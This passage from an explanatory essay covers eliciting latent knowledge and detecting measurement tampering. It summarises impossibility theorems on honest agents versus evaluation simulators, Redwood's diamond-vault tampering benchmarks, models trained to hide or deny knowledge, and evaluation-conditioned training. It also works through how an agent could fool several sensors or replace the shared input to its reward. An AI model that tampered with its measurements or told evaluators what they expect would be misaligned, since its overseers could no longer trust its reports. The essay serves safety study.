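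Suppose the designers train the robot to answer the question using shelves they have checked by hand. The robot could learn to report what its model contains about the shelf, or to predict what a person looking at the image would say. Both methods give the right answer in every checked case, but once a photograph hangs in front of the lens, the first gives "empty" and the second gives "parcel".

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into two theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable, so an honest answer can be false. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer its evaluator would consider correct.

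If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator. For instance, if photographs fool the evaluator in 1% of the training cases, an evaluation simulator can score 100%, while an honest agent that recognises the photographs scores 99%. The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honest agents and evaluation simulators then get the same training score, and a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce either.

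The second theorem rules out a guarantee, but training might still produce an honest agent. Real training methods have biases, for example towards simple rules, which might favour honesty or work against it. Researchers can also look inside the network instead of relying on its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they do not address the difficulty of finding the variable "parcel" in a learned model.

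Better checks still help where they are available. In an example from the paper, an AI answers questions from weather reports and learns that a wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its developers check its answers against another weather station, a capable agent will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the rest of the report.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2023, a team at Redwood Research tested whether information inside a network could expose false measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* describes four datasets, each pairing texts with several measurements of whether a claim is true. In the trusted part, the measurements are always correct. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the claim is false. A detection method receives the texts and measurements but not the true labels for the untrusted part.

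The best-known dataset consists of short Python programs. Each program puts a "Diamond" object into a list that represents a vault, and then a protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then test whether the greatest shine in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because the protector had already added an equally hard rock and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents.

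The score is the chance that a method ranks a random genuine case above a random faked one, so guessing scores 50%. A classifier trained on the true labels provides a ceiling.

| Dataset | Fact | Measurements | Results without the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
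| Generated stories | An AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in its transactions | The best method beat the baselines but stayed far below a nearly perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | A text meets a given condition | Whether an edited version has three features that the condition calls for | The best method beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
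| Function correctness | A program is correct | Whether it passes each test case | No method closed much of the gap, and simple baselines did best |

The paper reports the diamond results inconsistently. The four methods are well below the ceiling in the main text but close to it in the summary table.

The most successful method overall trains a simple classifier on the internal activity of a network that has learned to predict the measurements. The classifier learns to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that tampering only partly worked, and the researchers hope the classifier will also recognise tampering that worked completely. Another method removes from the internal activity the information that all measurements are positive, then trains a classifier on the trusted cases, so that the classifier has to use something else, ideally the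 fact.

The researchers created the mismatches in these datasets themselves, often from templates, and no AI system had tampered with anything. A method might therefore succeed by picking up patterns that real tampering wouldn't have.

### Models that know more than they report

In other experiments, researchers have trained models to give answers that don't match what the models know. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes two of these experiments. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared, but classifiers on the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as a word or the user's gender, while denying that they knew it.

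These results fit the finding that a classifier could tell false outputs of a code executor from correct ones in over 99% of pairs. A network often contains information about the fact even when its output doesn't match it. But in all these experiments the researchers could check their classifiers against the truth, which nobody can do for a fact that every sensor misreports.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to get better answers without looking inside the model. They accept flawed feedback but use each training prompt to tell the model what the flaw is. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt and hope the model will answer as that evaluator would want. In the warehouse, each training prompt might state the probability that a photograph fools the checker, and the prompt used after training would set it to zero.

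In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user depended on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. The model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time after ordinary training. When it was trained with prompts that described the evaluator's suggestibility, then tested with a prompt that gave it as zero, it accepted 21.6%. That figure is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the description in only six of them. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the model had plenty of practice at being honest. Training covered suggestibility from 0.5 to 1.5, and below 1 the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer.

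In another test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any of this training. People can check both sums and slant, so neither test shows whether a model would report a fact that its evaluators could not observe.

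### Adding more sensors

A designer who can't read the robot's beliefs can still add a second camera, a scale under the shelf and a scanner at the door. Independent sensors correct accidental errors well, as the calculation for two cameras showed. They also make tampering harder, but they don't change the robot's goal.

In the earlier example, a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 would spend at most 22 steps without reward to prepare for risk-free tampering. If each sensor takes five steps to fool, the robot gains by fooling four sensors but not five. A fifth sensor therefore solves the problem, unless there is a faster way to fool them all. If the five readings pass through one program before they become a reward, and the robot can replace that program's input in ten steps, it will do so, and a sixth sensor wouldn't help.

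The vault programs contain a shortcut of the same kind. A protector can fake the shine, the hardness and the printed contents one at a time, but some programs replace the whole vault with a fake that has all three properties. This also makes tampering harder to detect, because the best detection method learns from disagreement between the measurements. Separate fakes can produce that disagreement if one of them fails, but replacing the whole vault is less likely to.

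The number of sensors therefore matters less than whether they share a component that the agent can reach. For example, a customer who opens the parcel at home is a good check on a warehouse robot, but a poor one if the robot also answers the complaints. Arbital makes the same point about a channel added specifically to report interference, which works only until the agent can interfere with it too.
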